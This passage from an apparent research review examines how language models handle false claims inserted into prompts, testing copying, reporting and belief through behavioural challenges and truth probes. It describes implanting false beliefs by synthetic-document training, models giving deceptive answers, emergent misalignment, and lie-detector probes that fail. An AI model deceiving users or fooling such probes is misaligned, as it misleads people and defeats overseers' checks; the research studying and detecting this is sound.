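- mention the answer without asserting it ("Lima? What is the capital of Slovenia?");
- assert it of another entity ("The capital of Norway is Lima. What is the capital of Slovenia?");
- ask in words that cannot repeat the statement ("The capital of Slovenia is Lima. On which continent is Slovenia's capital?").

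A bare "Lima?" is unusual in a prompt and lacks the sentence pattern of the real statement. A quotation is more natural but may carry a warning. In an experiment from *Knowledge After Collapse*, researchers edited the earlier messages in conversations where models had already adopted a false answer. The models repeated the false claim in 70 of 167 cases when those messages asserted it, but in only 13 when the messages presented it as an unverified quotation. The false answer appeared in both versions, so copying alone cannot explain the difference. But "unverified" also tells the model to be careful, as the researchers acknowledge, so the difference overstates the effect of asserting the claim.

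A prompt can use the same word and sentence pattern as a false claim but make a true statement about another entity. Accuracy figures from Liu and Chu allow a rough comparison between the two. In three instruction-tuned models, a true statement about another entity lowered accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points, while a false one about the entity in the question lowered it by 17. Most of the loss from the false claim therefore depended on its being about the entity in the question. In the base version of Gemma 2 9B, however, the true statement lowered accuracy by 49 points and the false one by 28, so the result does not hold for every model.

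Changing the question removes another kind of copying. Models have attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If the prompt contains "The capital of Slovenia is Lima", repeating the first five words tends to make the model produce "Lima" again. Asking which continent the capital is on avoids this, because neither "Europe" nor "South America" appears in the prompt. But mentioning Lima may still make "South America" a more likely answer by association, so the researcher should also ask the same question after the sentence about Norway.

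#### A worked example

Suppose a model gives the following invented results. The middle column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of Lima's probability to Ljubljana's. This is a better measure than a single logit, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The last column assumes that the model always gives one of these two answers.

| Text before "What is the capital of Slovenia?" | Log-ratio | Probability of Lima |
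|---|---|---|
| (none) | −7.0 | 0.1% |
| Lima? | −5.5 | 0.4% |
| The capital of Norway is Lima. | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| The capital of Slovenia is Lima. | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The statement about Slovenia raises the log-ratio by 7.5. Mentioning Lima accounts for 1.5 of this, and putting Lima in a sentence about another country accounts for a further 1.5. The remaining 4.5, or 60 per cent of the effect, is due to reporting and acceptance together.

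This calculation assumes that the effects add on a log scale, so that copying contributes 3.0 to the log-ratio whether the sentence is about Norway or Slovenia. Copying's estimated share depends heavily on the scale. In percentage points, the sentence about Norway accounts for only 1.7 of the 62-point rise, which would make copying about 3 per cent of the effect instead of 40. The effects cannot add on both scales. The log scale is the more natural choice because entrainment raises logits, but the effects may not add on that scale either.

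The sentence about Slovenia shares more words with the question than the sentence about Norway does, so it probably produces more copying. The remaining 4.5 would then include some copying and be too high an estimate of the other two effects. A researcher can check this by rewording the question so that it no longer echoes the statement. If the remainder falls to 3.0, some of the original 4.5 was probably copying.

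The opposite error could occur if the model recognizes the claim as false, because its resistance to the claim would hide some of the copying. The remainder could even be negative. In the largest Cerebras-GPT model, a false statement about the entity raised the logit of the answer it gave by 2.30, while a related true statement raised the logit of its answer by 3.90.

### Reporting the document or answering from knowledge

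Even when copying has been ruled out, a model that answers "Lima" may only be reporting the text. This is sensible in the basic prompt, where the user supplies a sentence and then asks about it, and even more so when the model has no other information. Bronder notes that Claude Opus 5 had no evidence against the false colour codes in the prompt, so it could have been doing the task competently by repeating them.

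A direct test keeps the false statement and changes which source the model is told to use, as Jeripity Venkata did with the document-only and own-knowledge instructions. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the false sentence, for 100 questions. The last two columns split the own-knowledge results by how often people view the entity's Wikipedia page.

| Model | Document only | Own knowledge | Least-viewed third | Most-viewed third |
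|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 50.6 | 55.9 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | 70.8 | 76.5 | 39.4 |

(The overall figures are higher than the thirds imply, probably because they leave out replies that gave neither answer.)

Both prompts contain the same false sentence, so copying alone cannot explain why GPT-5.5 gives the false answer every time under one instruction and 6 per cent of the time under the other. The high rates for Llama and DeepSeek are harder to interpret. With no document, Llama answered only 49 per cent of the full set of questions correctly and DeepSeek only 40 per cent, so they often had no correct answer to give instead. They may also be worse at following the instruction. A recall check would help separate these explanations.

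Only the own-knowledge instruction warned about errors, so a better-controlled comparison would use "Based on this document, what is the capital of Slovenia?" and "Based on your own knowledge, what is the capital of Slovenia?", with everything else the same.

#### When the instruction is not enough

GPT-5.2 did much worse when Sun and colleagues told it to use its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 33.7 per cent with a plausible contradicting passage and 71.8 per cent with an implausible one. A model that copied or reported whatever it read would have done equally badly with both passages. This suggests that GPT-5.2 took account of how believable the passage was, which is closer to acceptance.

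The contrast with GPT-5.5 probably comes more from the materials than from the models. Sun and colleagues used questions with more than one acceptable answer and supported each answer with a whole passage. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences, mostly about settled facts. Sun and colleagues' materials give a model better reason to change its answer, even if the instruction forbids it.

Some instructions encourage reporting without appearing to. For example, Lai and Huang told models to check a passage and then answer from it. For events from before the models' training ended, this instruction increased adoption of false answers more on questions the models had answered correctly without a passage than on the others. On those questions, the models had the right answer available but gave the passage's answer, as the instruction partly required. The increase was probably smaller on the other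 questions because adoption was already high there.

Models can also make the reverse mistake and judge whether a claim is true when they should only report it. A user who says "I believe that the capital of Slovenia is Oz" holds that belief, even though it is false. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) describes models that fail to confirm such beliefs because they judge the claim instead. Adding one instruction raised their accuracy on false claims, so confusion about the task caused much of the problem. When a researcher asks what a text states, the model may therefore answer whether the statement is true.

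#### A switch between the two sources

Minder and colleagues used their paired instructions, which tell a model to follow a statement or ignore it, to study how models switch between answering from the prompt and answering from prior knowledge. They first trained models to follow both instructions, raising accuracy to 85–95 per cent. They then copied internal activity from one prompt into the other to find where the instruction took effect. In each model, they could switch the source of the answer by adjusting activity along a single direction in one layer. The same adjustment worked in versions of the models without the extra training, and on prompts with no instruction about which source to use.

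If one adjustment can make a model answer "Paris" again after the prompt "The capital of France is London", the statement has not erased the remembered answer. The model still has both answers available and selects between them.

### What keeping the sources apart does not show

A model that answers "Lima" when asked to use the document and "Ljubljana" when asked to use its own knowledge can tell the two sources apart. It still remembers its original answer and can avoid copying when the task requires it, but this does not show that it rejects the document's statement.

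A request to answer from "your own knowledge" is ambiguous, because it can mean either what the model learned in training or what it now takes to be true. In the World Cup example, a model might learn only from the prompt that Spain have replaced Argentina as champions. If the user then asks it to answer from its own knowledge, "Argentina" is a reasonable reply. The model might still accept that Spain are now the champions, just as a person can believe the news and remember what they thought before reading it.

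Asking about each of these separately would remove the ambiguity. The table shows the answers to expect from a model that has learned the real capital when its prompt contains "The capital of Slovenia is Lima".

| Question | If it only copies | If it reports but rejects the claim | If it accepts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city does the text name? | Lima | Lima | Lima |
| Which city would you have named before reading it? | Lima | Ljubljana | Ljubljana |
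| Which city is actually the capital? | Lima | Ljubljana | Lima |

No single row separates copying, reporting and acceptance, but the last two rows together do. The existing test closest to the last question is Lai and Huang's, which asked models for the answer they believed. The models still gave false answers to questions they had got right without a passage. Reporting is less likely to explain these answers, because the instruction did not ask for it. But the models could have copied them, or could have only guessed correctly the first time. Even a sincere-looking answer to "Which city is actually the capital?" is a single reply, and a model could give it without using the claim in any related reasoning.

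## Behavioural tests of belief

Behavioural tests of belief check whether a claim affects more than a model's answer to one question, and whether it survives challenge. For example, a model that has accepted that Lima is the capital of Slovenia should plan a visit to the Slovenian parliament as a trip to Lima, and should not drop the claim as soon as someone expresses doubt.

### What "believe" means here

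Here, a model "believes" a claim if it tends to reason from the claim and stand by it. The word implies nothing about whether the model has experiences. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) use "belief" similarly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, as shorthand for what their tests measure. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can attribute beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

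The main advantage of this usage is that it makes belief testable. It also fits the practical question of whether a false sentence on a web page will affect a model's later work. It allows for degrees, since a model might use a claim when writing code but abandon it in an argument. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) define belief depth as the degree to which a claim behaves like knowledge from a model's original training. They assess it by how widely the model uses the claim, how well the claim survives challenge, and whether the model represents the claim internally as it does known facts.

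An actor can reason from a false premise and defend it without believing it, so these behaviours alone don't establish belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing the belief. Because liars also defend what they say, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, separate belief (how likely a speaker thinks a claim is to be true) from commitment (how firmly the speaker would defend it). The models they tested often reported more commitment than belief when giving deceptive answers.

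Because a model may be playing a role, no single test can prove that it believes a claim, but the tests are still useful. Actors drop their roles when the play ends, so researchers can change the circumstances and see whether the model still relies on the claim. If it did so in every circumstance, calling its behaviour a role would make little difference to predicting it.

### Giving a model a false fact

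Slocum and colleagues tested 24 facts, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, and grouped them by how plausible they would seem to the model.

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Events before the end of the training data | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022. |
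| Events after the end of the training data | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime in Syria failed in December 2024. |

All 24 facts were meant to be false, although one, an attack on Minnesota legislators in June 2025, did happen. Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, much more material than a one-sentence statement provides. The cake description, for example, also recommends frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.

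They gave the model these facts in three ways:

- **Prompting.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, all meant to be as convincing as possible. The researchers used the one that most often led the model to choose the false description over the true one when it saw both.
- **Editing weights.** An algorithm changed selected weights so that a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" led to a new answer.
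- **Training on synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Only the first method resembles statement insertion. The other two provide a comparison with facts that the model carries in its weights.

### Using the fact in related work

Three of the tests look for the false fact in tasks that do not ask about it directly.

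| Test | Task for the cake fact | Sign of the false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven | The code sets the oven to 450°F for cakes |
| Causal implication | Advise on heat safety in a commercial bakery | The advice assumes ovens at 450°F |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | The estimate allows for the wear on hotter ovens |

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompted and trained models used the false facts widely, but used the egregious ones less in downstream tasks. Models with edited weights mostly did not use the false facts. Prompted models gave the false answers just as often when the researchers asked direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, so they were not simply copying English phrases from the prompt.

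But a response can mention a false fact without relying on it. One of the subtle facts was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked for an estimate of the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance in the north-eastern United States. The prompted model cited the Fibonacci theory as a reason for the programmes' growth and estimated $23 million. The edited model did not mention the theory and estimated $23.4 million. The trained model cited it and estimated $66 million. Single estimates vary too much to show what caused these differences, but the similarity of the first two suggests that the prompted model may have mentioned the theory without it affecting the estimate. Asking for the estimate many times, with and without the false fact, would show whether the fact changes the number.

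The scoring rules also differ between tests. If a response to a causal question mentioned neither the false fact nor the true one, the judge usually counted it as fitting the true one. In the rough estimates, the judge called such responses ambiguous, and the researchers left them out. Suppose 24 of 100 responses about bakeries assume the false 450°F, 6 assume the true 350°F and 70 give no temperature. The false fact would score 24 per cent under the first rule and 80 per cent (24 out of 30) under the second. The rates from the two tests are therefore not comparable, and each should come with the number of responses left out.

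### Challenging the fact

Slocum and colleagues then compared the model's answers to ordinary questions with its answers under three kinds of pressure:

- **An instruction to doubt.** The prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught".
- **A critique.** The model read an answer that recommended 450°F, had to identify what was false in it, and then answered the question again.
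- **A debate.** Over four turns, Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out contradictions and argued that cakes do not bake at 450°F.

Prompted models gave up the false facts much more often under all three than trained models, which mostly kept them, except for some of the egregious ones.

Responses about the Kansas abortion amendment, which voters actually rejected, show the difference clearly. When instructed to doubt, the prompted model correctly answered that the amendment had failed, while the trained model answered that it had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. In the critique, the prompted model even gave the share who had voted against it, 59 per cent, so the false prompt had evidently not erased the true result.

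The debate is harder to interpret. After several rounds of criticism, the prompted model apologised and called its own account "problematic", but it never said that the amendment had failed. Some of the debate's effect may therefore be deference to an insistent opponent, which is weak evidence of what the model takes to be true.

Trained models were not entirely consistent either. One that had learned a false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There is no simple answer to whether this model "believes" the law, because it has one of the dispositions relevant to belief and lacks another.

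Longer reasoning made little difference to trained models. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the false facts and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. Its use of the false facts did not consistently fall, and it changed its position during reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. One response mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still gave 450°F as the answer.

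### What giving way shows

Slocum and colleagues infer from these results that prompting does not change a model's underlying beliefs. One of their control experiments supports this. Models told to pretend that a false fact was true gave the false answer to direct questions but often abandoned it when told to examine their reasoning. Models given the convincing prompts behaved the same way.

They also put models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending models then gave up the subtle facts and the events from before the training cutoff much more often than the trained models did. Running the same scenarios with the convincing prompts would help show whether models given those prompts were pretending too. But *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* calls using harmful beliefs only a slight improvement, and adds that even this is not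 entirely true.

Another possible explanation for the results is that the prompted model's system prompt conflicts with its training, and the instruction to doubt is new evidence about which to trust. A model that had sincerely accepted the prompt could revise that belief after reading the instruction. The instruction is even misleading in this case, because nobody had trained the prompted model on anything false.

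Under Bayes' rule, the same challenge can overturn one belief and leave another almost intact. In this invented example, the challenge divides both models' odds on the false fact by 90.

| Source of the false fact | Odds before | Probability before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 1 to 10 | 0.09 |
| Training | 999 to 1 | 0.999 | 11 to 1 | 0.92 |

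Before the challenge, both models would nearly always answer "450°F". Only the trained model would still do so afterwards, even though both had initially treated the false fact as probably true and both responded to the challenge in the same way. On this account, a model that changes its answer when challenged held the belief, but with weak support.

An experiment in the appendix of *Believe It or Not* makes it hard to argue that a model never believed a claim just because it gives the claim up when contradicted. Slocum and colleagues gave models trained on a false fact a fictional web search result that contradicted it, and many of them gave it up. They then gave the original model, which had not been trained on the false fact, a search result that supported it. For most kinds of fact, the original model moved about as far from the truth as the trained models had moved towards it. By the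 same argument, the original model would never have believed much of what it learned in its ordinary training.

In related experiments, a full description of the fact had the weakest effect when it was in the system prompt and the strongest when it came from a web search. The main comparison used only system prompts, although the prompts chosen worked better than pasting in the description. A model might therefore be more likely to maintain a false claim when challenged if it found the claim through a search tool than if the same words were in its system prompt.

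Testing a claim for which the model has no competing answer in memory would help to separate the explanations. A researcher could tell a model that the capital of Zorland, an invented country, is Oslo, then challenge this claim in the same way as the claim that Slovenia's capital is Lima. If the model abandons both claims equally often, it probably gives up anything it learns from a prompt readily. If it keeps the claim about Zorland but abandons the one about Slovenia, the reason is probably that it remembers Ljubljana as Slovenia's capital.

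### Role-played historical figures

Sturgeon and colleagues applied similar tests to models playing characters from the past. Ten of the characters were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers collected 120 claims that are now known to be false but that the character would probably have believed. One of the claims for Darwin was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

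In the challenge test, the researchers wrote the claim into the conversation as if the model had just made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the tested model's response defended the claim. In the generalization test, the tested model answered a question whose answer depended on the claim, and the judge decided whether the answer had been reasoned from the claim.

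They created the characters in four ways. Two used only the prompt, which contained either a description of the character or up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. Open character training, the most extensive method, used a written account of the character's outlook, along with self-descriptions in the character's voice.

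For comparison, they also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious more generally. They used different claims for these models, including denials of historical atrocities.

| Method | Model | Claims defended | Claims used in further reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.2% | 34.5% |
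| Persona fine-tuning | Qwen 3 8B | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Open character training | Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Open character training | Qwen 3 8B | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Emergent misalignment | Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 82% |

Models defended a larger share of the claims with each deeper method, so the two prompt-based methods scored below persona fine-tuning. With a system prompt alone, Llama identified itself as the character in every reply to questions about its identity, so the low scores do not mean that the models failed to adopt their personas. As in the experiments on false facts, models reasoned from a claim more often than they defended it.

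A model may also withdraw a claim when challenged because its character would do so. The prompt for Darwin describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so he might well reconsider on hearing that many experts disagree. Sturgeon and colleagues observed that models often withdrew a claim while staying in character.

Their controls show that modesty cannot be the whole explanation. After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended 64.9 per cent of true claims that the character would have accepted, but 14.2 per cent of the character's false beliefs. A modest Darwin with no access to modern science should have defended both about equally. Llama's own knowledge of which claims are true apparently affected how it played the role. The role still had some effect, since Llama defended only 0.5 per cent of false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

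Models also give way on true claims, which is another reason not to treat giving way as proof of disbelief. Even after persona fine-tuning, Llama failed to defend about a third of the true claims. The misaligned version of Llama defended only 35 per cent of ordinary truths, and the misaligned version of Qwen only 21 per cent. A defence rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rate for facts that the model certainly knows. A researcher who challenges the statement about Lima should also challenge "The capital of Norway is Oslo" in the same words.

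These rates are averages over characters whose individual rates varied widely. For persona fine-tuning on Llama, the standard deviation across the 15 characters was 11.4 points, nearly as large as the average of 14.2. All the challenges used the same two sentences, so different wording could give quite different rates. Each exchange also ran only once.

### Judging the answer in a fresh context

Another way to test whether a model was only following instructions is to remove the instructions and show the model its answer again. Asad and colleagues did this with models that had given deceptive answers, some because the prompt told them to and others without being asked.

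The models first rated how likely each answer was to be correct. In one set of ethical scenarios, an instruction to answer incorrectly lowered the average rating that Qwen3-32B gave its own answers by 0.813 on a scale from 0 to 1. That could simply follow from the instruction, since a model that has agreed to give a wrong answer has an obvious reason to rate it as wrong. The researchers therefore repeated the rating:

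1. They saved the question and the model's final answer.
2. They opened a new conversation with the same model, leaving out the original instruction and the earlier ratings.
3. They asked how likely the answer was to be correct, using the same ten-point scale.
4. Where possible, they also recorded the probability that the model gave to "True" when judging the answer true or false.

The ratings stayed low in the new conversation, so the original instruction was not their only cause. Asad and colleagues point out that the answer is still visible, so the model may be judging it afresh based on its content. They also caution that such ratings do not establish an internal state of belief.

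The method has a more serious limitation when it is applied to an inserted statement. A new conversation removes the statement along with the instructions, and the statement may have been the model's only reason for its answer. In the World Cup example, a model that sensibly accepted the news about Spain may rate "Spain" as wrong in a new conversation because the news is no longer in its prompt. The rating would then measure what the model retained from training, which the no-statement control already measures.

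Keeping the statement and removing only the instructions would be more useful. After a model answers "Lima", the researcher can ask it to rate that answer in two new conversations.

| Text in the new conversation | Meaning of a low rating for "Lima" |
|---|---|
| The question and the answer | The model does not accept Lima on the basis of its training alone. |
| The question, the answer and the statement about Slovenia | The model does not accept Lima even with the statement in front of it. |

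If the rating of Lima is low without the statement and high with it, the statement is persuading the model again, or at least leading it to report the statement's claim. If both ratings are low, the original answer probably came from the instructions or from copying. The researcher should also ask for a rating of a city that neither the statement nor the model has mentioned, such as Nairobi. If the statement raises the ratings of Lima and Nairobi equally, it has made the model rate any answer higher and has not persuaded it about Lima.

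## What internal representations show

Behavioural tests of belief depend on what a model writes, but researchers can also examine the numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers to tell true statements from false ones. If a model answers "Lima" while its internal activity still represents the claim as false, a probe could detect a difference that doesn't show in the answer. But probe results are hard to interpret because probes can also respond to other properties of a sentence, such as whether it follows an instruction.

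### How a truth probe works

A model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Building a probe from them takes four steps:

1. Collect simple statements that are known to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".
2. Run each one through the model and record the activations at its last token, where the model can draw on all the earlier words.
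3. Find a set of weights that separates the true statements from the false ones.
4. Apply the same weights to new statements.

For a statement with activations h, the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

The weights w define a "truth direction", and b is a constant. In logistic regression, the most common method, the score is the log-odds that the statement is true. A score of 0 means a probability of 0.50, and a score of 2 means 0.88.

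Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probed the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 12 of 32. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On statements about animals, all four kinds of probe they tried reached an AUROC of 1.0. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes had been detecting something the model had learned.

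A probe can rank statements well without giving accurate probabilities. Bao and colleagues had the same model answer trivia questions and kept only the answers that a probe rated as more likely true than false. This raised accuracy from 55 to 64 per cent. The probe accepted about 80 per cent of the answers. More than a third of these were wrong, and about a fifth of the rejected answers were right, so a single probe reading is weak evidence of whether an answer is correct.

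Scores also shift when the format of the prompt changes, even if the statement does not. Sturgeon and colleagues handle this by rescaling them:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) ÷ (average for true statements − average for false statements)

On this scale, a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. If the average raw scores for false and true statements were −3 and 2, a statement with a raw score of −1 would have a calibrated score of 0.4.

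### Two studies that seem to disagree

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a probe would classify the false facts they had given to Llama 3.3 70B as true. They trained the probe on 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions, then applied it to questions with one false option and one real one. They counted a false fact as represented like a belief when the probe rated the false option as true and the real option as false. Most of the facts they had put in a prompt met this criterion, except the egregious ones. By this measure, a convincing prompt changed the model's internal state as well as its answers.

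By contrast, in a stricter test, new probes could distinguish false facts placed in the prompt from true statements. The researchers gave a smaller model 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and trained the probes specifically to find the false ones. They trained each probe on all the topics except one and tested it on the remaining topic. The probes missed only some of the most plausible false facts that the model had learned from synthetic documents.

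The stricter test does not prove disbelief either. Slocum and colleagues examined one of these probes, from a model trained on documents, and found that it relied partly on signs that a scenario was hypothetical and on how ordinary a claim was. The documents often presented the false facts as surprising, so the probe may have detected surprise. Including true facts implanted in the same way controls for some such clues, but not all.

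Sturgeon and colleagues, who had models play historical figures, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They report that a persona prompt changed what the model said but had little effect on what it represented as true. They did find one selective effect, in Llama 3.3 70B. The change in score from adding the persona was 0.86 higher for false claims the character would have believed than for false claims on similar topics the character would have rejected. If the scores are read as log-odds, a difference of 0.86 multiplies the odds of truth by about 2.4.

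This gap doesn't mean that the claims came to look true. The table shows how average scores in layer 30, where the gap was 0.97, changed after the persona prompt.

| Kind of statement | Change in score |
|---|---|
| False, but the character would have believed it | −0.91 |
| False, and the character would have rejected it | −1.88 |
| True, and accepted in the character's time | −1.61 |
| True in any period, such as a simple fact | −2.38 |

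All four averages fell, with the average for the character's false beliefs falling least. The figures for this layer are also doubtful. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text and found that it did no better than chance on chat-format text in layers 24 to 30. It had an AUROC of 0.92 in layer 56, the source of the 0.86 figure.

#### What could explain the difference

The two studies used the same 70-billion-parameter model but differed in almost everything else.

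| | Slocum and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Argues for the false fact | Describes a character |
| Statements tested | The fact itself, against the real one | 120 claims of each kind per character |
| Probe's training text | Multiple-choice answers in chat format | Plain statements |
| Place of the statement | The model's own answer | The user's message |
| Layer | 35 | 30 and 56 |
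| Measure | Share of readings reversed | Average change in score |

The most important difference is probably the content of the prompt. A prompt written to convince a model that cakes bake at 450°F directly supports the answer that the probe then rates. The prompt for Darwin describes his manner and the limits of his knowledge but does not mention the luminiferous aether. The model has to infer that he would have believed in it, and nothing in the prompt suggests that the aether exists.

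The two studies also use different measures. A reversal shows which option the probe scored higher but not by how much, so a small change can reverse two options that started close together. The same change would appear small in an average change in score. Both studies could therefore have found modest changes.

Whether a statement appears in the user's message or in the model's own reply seems to matter less, though a model might well treat the first as the user's claim and the second as its own. Sturgeon and colleagues report that re-scoring their statements by the method of Slocum and colleagues changed the results little. The appendix section they cite for this covers only how stable the probes were under fine-tuning, so it does not show how large the change was.

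The answer format may matter more. When Slocum and colleagues applied their probe to ordinary chat replies instead of multiple-choice answers, the prompted facts scored as less true. The probe was also less reliable in that format, making many more errors on the unaltered model.

A better comparison would use the same probe, layer and set of claims throughout, and vary only the prompt and where the claim appears. One prompt would state that the capital of Slovenia is Lima, and the other would describe a character who believes it. The researcher would then use the probe to score the claim in the user's message and in the model's reply. If the score changed only with the first prompt, the direct statement would be the cause.

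### Truth, likelihood or obedience

A probe learns whatever best separates the true statements from the false ones in its training data. In ordinary text, true statements also tend to be likely, widely believed and appropriate as answers, so the probe may be detecting any of these properties.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated some of them by writing prompts in which the false answer had the other property:

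- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model is more likely to give another one.
- **Persona's belief.** The prompt describes someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Instruction-following.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The right answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets.

Another test used role-play. Models answered questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as a helpful assistant and once as a conspiracy theorist or another character with false beliefs. In one version, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the prompt. In the other, both answers followed the character's prompt. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

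| Probe trained on | Role-play, separate prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Chat replies, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

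An answer's likelihood hardly affected these four probes, but whether it followed instructions severely affected three of them. A score of 0.07 means that the probe nearly always rated a wrong answer in the requested brackets above the right answer in other brackets. In statement insertion, a model that reports what a document states is also doing what the prompt seems to ask, so a probe could mark "Lima" as true for that reason alone.

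The poor score in the first row is also a reason for caution about the persona results of Sturgeon and colleagues, who trained a similar probe on plain statements and applied it to the same model. They used different statements and layers, so this score does not show how well their probe worked.

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row. Its training data included questions where the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer, so the model could not both obey and answer truthfully. The probe's perfect score on instruction-following is therefore unsurprising. The role-play results are better evidence because the training data contained no characters of that kind. Other unwanted influences probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on role-play with the same prompt.

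#### Claims that only the prompt supports

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on general facts also work when the evidence for an answer is in the prompt. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B with passages followed by right or wrong answers, and with news articles followed by accurate or inaccurate summaries. The probes generally distinguished correct answers and summaries from incorrect ones, and worked better when the prompt listed the possible answers or gave examples.

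This suggests that a probe can respond to support from the prompt as well as to remembered facts, which fits the results for prompts that argue for a false fact. The question-answering results are weaker evidence for this, because answers that agree with a passage about science are usually also true, so the model could have recognized them from memory. The news summaries come closer to testing the effect of the prompt alone, and passages about invented entities would be a better test than either.

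The probes performed almost as well on multiple-choice questions after two correct and three incorrect examples as after five correct ones. A few wrong answers about other subjects therefore need not make a probe much less accurate on the next answer.

#### Negated sentences

A probe that detects truth should rate "Paris is not in Japan" as true. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. With Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They worked on four with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, and all six with its instruction-tuned version. The researchers conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5, meaning anything better than chance, as a success.

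Negating the question can also worsen the performance of a classifier trained on a model's activations. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on activations from just before models answered "Is the proposed answer correct?". Its AUROC was 0.815, but fell to 0.650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", even though the proposed answer was the same.

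Jang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by comparing activations for the same answer under different instructions. The activations differed mainly along a few directions, typically eight, which reflected how the model had to express its judgement. Removing these directions from the classifier raised its score on the negated question to 0.802. For negated questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the same step raised the score from 0.504 to 0.827. A classifier can thus score poorly because of how the model is told to answer, even when the model's judgement is intact. They also found that most of the disruption arose in later layers, which is a reason to take readings from the middle of a model as well as near its end.

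### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A probe that works at the start of a conversation may give reversed readings later. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied both answers in turn, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, and added up the differences over many questions. A negative total means the probe tends to rate wrong answers as more factual.

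In a warm-up test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two deliberately wrong answers. The probe's total became negative, so the probe had been detecting something closer to the expected answer than to the truth. The researchers then trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts to make it ignore this trick.

The new probe's readings still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model appeared to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. Readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about chakras reversed. The model's accuracy followed the same pattern, falling from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions and from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras.

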